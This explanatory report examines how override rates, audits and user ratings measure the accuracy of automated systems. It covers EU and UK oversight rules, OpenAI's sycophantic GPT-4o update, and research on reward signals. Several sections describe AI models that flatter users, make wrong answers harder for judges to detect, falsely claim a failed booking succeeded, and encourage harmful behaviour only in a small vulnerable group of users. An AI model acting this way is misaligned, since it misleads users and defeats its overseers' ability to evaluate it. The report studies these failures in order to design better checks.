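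An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as Smart Check, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 14 and 26 are in the chapter that the amendment postponed. Article 72 is in another chapter but covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

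The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its Article 22 generally protects people from decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a computer makes alone. Official guidelines, quoted in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, explain that a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatic profiles without any real influence on the result. (AEPD is Spain's data protection regulator.)

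| Rule | Does it require records of overrides? | Does it require records of outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, only the ability to override | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Only if the system's automatic logs include them | Only if the provider's instructions ask for them |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Not by name, but they can be part of the performance data | It requires performance data but no particular way to find the right answers |
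| GDPR, Article 22 | No, though they can help to show that reviewers have real influence | No |

Article 72 comes closest to requiring outcome monitoring, but it doesn't require anyone to check a random sample of cases that the system left alone. The details may come from technical standards that the EU's standards bodies are still writing. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight.

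### Mistaken assumptions about human oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) challenges the belief that adding a person to an automated process makes it safe. Several of the assumptions it criticises also affect how an override rate should be interpreted.

An override rate is evidence of an algorithm's accuracy only if reviewers are free to disagree with it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Officially, advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In those offices, a low override rate reflected the managers' orders and was not evidence of the algorithm's accuracy.

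Reviewers may also fail to use their freedom to correct unfair results. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

Explanations don't reliably help reviewers either. In a 2021 study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, simple explanations attached to wrong recommendations made the clinicians' choices less accurate.

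The EDPS also says that human oversight cannot compensate for a bad system. In May 2026 it published the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions that advises against using any system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. That advice is sensible if the interventions are necessary, but fussy reviewers can also frequently override a good system.

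### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has its own version of the GDPR. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the regulator, the ICO, says that a reviewer should assess each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant facts, have the authority to change the result and understand the system's limits. Organisations should also record what the reviewer did.

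This guidance was still a draft in August 2026, when Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described it as the clearest sign of the ICO's thinking. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI, which courts will have to take into account.

A trained official with full authority could pass the ICO's test by reading every file and still miss most of the model's errors. Spot checks don't satisfy the test, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement, but random spot checks are a good way to measure accuracy. An organisation may therefore need people to review every decision to meet the legal test, and a separate random audit to measure how often the model is wrong.

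The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change a decision that someone has challenged, because frequent changes may point to a faulty system. Like American insurers' reversal rates, this figure covers only the people who complain.

### Could these checks expose a bad model?

Suppose two welfare offices each review 1,000 outputs from their own model and override 50. The first office has a good model, which is wrong 50 times. Its careful reviewers catch 40 of the errors and reject 10 correct outputs. The second office has a bad model, which is wrong 200 times. Its careless reviewers catch 42 of the errors and reject 8 correct outputs. The regulators' suggested checks would give roughly these results:

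| Check | Good model, careful reviewers | Bad model, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Overrides that were correct | 80% | 84% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 21 |
| Two reviewers agree when they judge separately | 96% | 92% |
| Errors in a random 100 of the accepted outputs | 1 | 17 |

The EDPS checklist and the ICO's audit toolkit both recommend keeping a log of overrides. In this example, the offices can't be told apart from the log, and the careless one even looks slightly better if an expert checks its overrides. The EDPS paper mentions a real system with the same override rate, VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises the question of whether they were exercising their own judgement, but that can't be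 determined from the figure.

Planted errors expose the careless reviewers. The EDPS recommends them, calling them "anomaly injections", and compares them to the fake weapons that airport software adds to X-ray images to keep screeners alert. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", where an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information. In the example, these tests would also show that the first model is good. If its reviewers catch 80% of errors and override only 5% of outputs, the model can be wrong at most about 6% of the time. For the second office, the same calculation gives an error rate anywhere from 0% to 24%, because its 50 overrides could be mostly needless. The tests would therefore reveal the second office's bad reviewers without showing that its model is bad.

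The EDPS also suggests having two people judge important cases separately. This helps only if they make different mistakes. The careless reviewers in the example disagree more often than the careful ones, but reviewers who approved everything without looking would always agree.

Checking the random sample of accepted outputs identifies the bad model directly. The EDPS checklist includes sampling, such as 10% of decision logs, and recommends including both positive and negative results. For a system like Smart Check, that would include applications the model never flagged. But a log records only what the model and the staff decided. An auditor who reads it without investigating the applicants would count the acceptance of a well-hidden fraud as a correct decision.

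## ChatGPT: user ratings used as a training signal

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on investigations that predated the model, but a company that runs a chatbot can keep training its model on how users react to it. In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

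OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched early reactions over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

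### How a reward signal shapes a model

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, which repeats three steps:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. OpenAI scores the answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like such answers. Some signals count for more than others.
3. OpenAI adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

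Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the honest answer still does better on the main signal.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If several changes each slightly reduce the honest answer's lead over the flattering one, the flattering answer can win even though no single change would have been enough. OpenAI called its explanation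 an early assessment and didn't say how heavily it weighted each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

The two accounts also leave it unclear how new the use of ratings was. The first describes ratings as a normal part of training OpenAI's models, while the second says the update introduced an additional signal based on them. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the company had used data it had collected for years in this way.

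### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off |

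None of the offline tests specifically measured sycophancy. The expert testers didn't name it as the problem either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between good results and the testers' vague unease, and it launched the update because the users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the tests and the trial over the experts.

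The trial and test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The user trial counted thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so ratings could have risen whether the answers had improved or only become more flattering. The offline tests couldn't show which had happened. Only the expert testers' unease could have warned OpenAI, but the company doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so it's hard to know how much weight their doubts deserved.

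OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when metrics look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback. It did not promise in either account to stop training on ratings.

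### Few users rate, and they aren't typical

Most users never rate an answer. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found in *Reading Between the Lines* that 372 programmers at Google rated about 200 of the roughly 36,000 answers a coding assistant gave them over nine weeks, or 0.6%. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on an answer they love, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages, according to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bond with the chatbot, so they are of little use for judging how well it handles a tax question.

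People who do rate tend to be very pleased or very annoyed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) warns that a simple average of their ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from a system's true quality.

Suppose users are satisfied with 8,000 of 10,000 answers. If they rate 1% of the answers that satisfy them and 5% of those that don't, the company receives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although users were satisfied with 80% of the answers.

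A company could correct for those two rates if it knew them, but it usually doesn't know them. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* tested statistical corrections on simulated ratings, and every version that made only weak assumptions about which users leave ratings missed the true average by 22 to 33 percentage points. A company could instead ask for a rating after a random sample of answers, though some users would ignore the request.

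The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, notes that complaints about basic failures may become rarer as models improve. Other kinds of conversation would then make up a larger share of the rated sample, even if they were no more common than before.

### People reward agreement

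More ratings from more typical users wouldn't help if people rate bad advice highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made the model treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

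People whose actions the model endorsed rated its answers 0.46 points (about 9%) higher on a seven-point scale, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

Nobody knew who was at fault in those conflicts. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, as the person the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. Participants still rated an answer that took their side 0.64 points higher than one that agreed with the forum. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in the final version of the study, in which the gap was 0.90 points.

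The experiments compared agreement with criticism and included no neutral answer, so part of the gap may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. Either preference would teach a model not to criticise. Even a small gap matters because training repeatedly adjusts the model towards the higher-rated kind of answer. GPT-4o already had some tendency to side with users before the April update, since a version from November 2024 had taken the user's side in all four disputes.

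Real ratings show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues used a model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. It flagged those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over decisions that depended on the user's own values. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or wording in ways that didn't reflect their values, and these users often expressed regret.

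That difference makes sense, because users can mark down only the harms they notice. But the study can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so it doesn't prove that they preferred the harmful one.

### When a model trains on approval

User ratings become a less reliable measure of accuracy once developers train a model to raise them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

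Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on human judges. They trained one model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs, using rewards that approximated human approval. For the questions, they tried one reward built from judgements of similar answers and another built from people's general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed two simple tests of the kind that human judges tend to write.

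The researchers then had people judge answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The detection rates below cover problems that the model got wrong both times:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
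| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Mostly, the models' mistakes had become harder to spot. One model backed wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and the other wrote convoluted programs that passed the judges' tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and spent at least as long on the new answers, so fatigue doesn't explain the drop in their accuracy. More judges might not help much, since a misleading argument can fool many people, just as several radiologists can miss the same faint fracture.

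The models were small and are now old. But when the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' answers improved and misled judges far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

#### Hearts and goodbyes

In a similar test that Meta ran with real users, Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers would receive a heart. At first, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none of which was directly optimised for hearts.

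The team then used the predictions as a reward, alongside signals for helpfulness and safety, and tried three versions on at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, and in one example it answered a greeting by telling the user that it had been nice chatting. The versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

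A company that looked only at hearts would have chosen the third version, which had the lowest helpfulness score. The gain of 28% amounted to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. (The helpfulness score is also a proxy, since it comes from a model that imitates paid raters.)

Keeping some users' ratings out of training wouldn't make those ratings a good check on accuracy again. Those users also like flattery and friendly goodbyes, so their ratings would rise too. OpenAI needs a measure that flattery can't raise, such as the share of facts that experts find correct in a random sample of answers. Its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction might help, but Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to predict from an answer.

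#### Harm to a few users

Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a small group. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Simulated users tended to rate it lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim it had booked them. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of their trips.

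In another setting, users told the model about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage the behaviour, while it gave the others appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

A developer who read 100 random conversations would see about two with such users on average, and have a 13% chance of seeing none. The experiment shows that good ratings and good benchmark scores can't rule out this problem. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice, because real users may not rate as the simulated ones did.

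### What ratings are good for

OpenAI still considers ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The conversations that users mark down are therefore worth reading, much as the Mayo Clinic used overrides to find alerts that needed attention. But the number of thumbs-down is not an error count, since most users who get a bad answer don't rate it.

Ratings are also somewhat related to whether people keep using a product. Han and colleagues found that when the share of thumbs-down on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 7% lower. The same increase in the share of hearts went with 8% higher odds. These are correlations, and a user may stay with a chatbot because it flatters them.

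A low rating can also penalize a correct decision. Han and colleagues noticed that users rarely react well to a chatbot's refusals, even appropriate ones. Their model for predicting heart reactions therefore sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, and they relied on a separate safety signal to counteract this.

### What users do next

Users who never click a rating button may still thank the chatbot, rephrase the question or explain what it got wrong. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of each message the Google programmers wrote after an answer. The model found negative sentiment in about 7% of all their messages and positive sentiment in 1%, so this method provided a signal more than 13 times as often as the rating buttons. The model's judgments matched human labels in 75% of a sample.

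A complaint can get the programmer a better answer, while thanks usually achieve nothing, so the seven-to-one ratio doesn't mean that most answers were bad. The sentiment also reflects the user's opinion of an answer, and an answer the user likes may still be incorrect, or the reverse.

The language model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers removed them and judged only the programmer's own words. That makes sense for measuring satisfaction, but an error message may be better evidence than an angry remark for measuring accuracy. The failed code could, however, be the programmer's own.

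#### Training on corrections

A correction contains more information than a thumbs-down because it can explain what was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this to train a model in four steps:

1. Take an answer and the user's next message.
2. Calculate how likely the model was to write each word of the answer.
3. Show the model the user's next message and calculate the probabilities again.
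4. Train the model to make words more likely if their probability rose, and less likely if it fell.

For example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and complains when the model answers "yes" and adds that water is wet. Given the complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words, so training discourages them but not the "yes". A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer.

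The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures they report, including a rise from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 percentage points on a general test of answer quality but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding prompts.

Other researchers are more cautious. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined users' follow-up messages in two large collections of conversations and concluded that they are useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) collected users' private thoughts about why an answer disappointed them, which their messages may leave out. A language model then used those thoughts to write a better answer.

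#### The meaning of silence

Some user actions are useful signals even though they leave no message, such as copying an answer into a document. But *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user who doesn't copy an answer hasn't necessarily rejected it. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, even one they enjoy. A company that judged its chatbot by how often users copied its answers would therefore underrate the chatbot's casual conversation.

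Follow-up messages are also missing for some answers, because the last answer in a conversation never gets one. The Google programmers had about 6,300 conversations, so about one answer in six had no reply. When there was no reply, the programmer may have got what they needed or given up. Users are also unlikely to correct a wrong answer that they believe.

Learning from replies also does not remove the incentive to flatter. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method trains the model to give each user what they want. If someone objects to fair criticism, the model may learn to withhold it. A developer could reduce this risk by training only on complaints that can be checked, such as reports that code crashed or an answer ignored the requested format.
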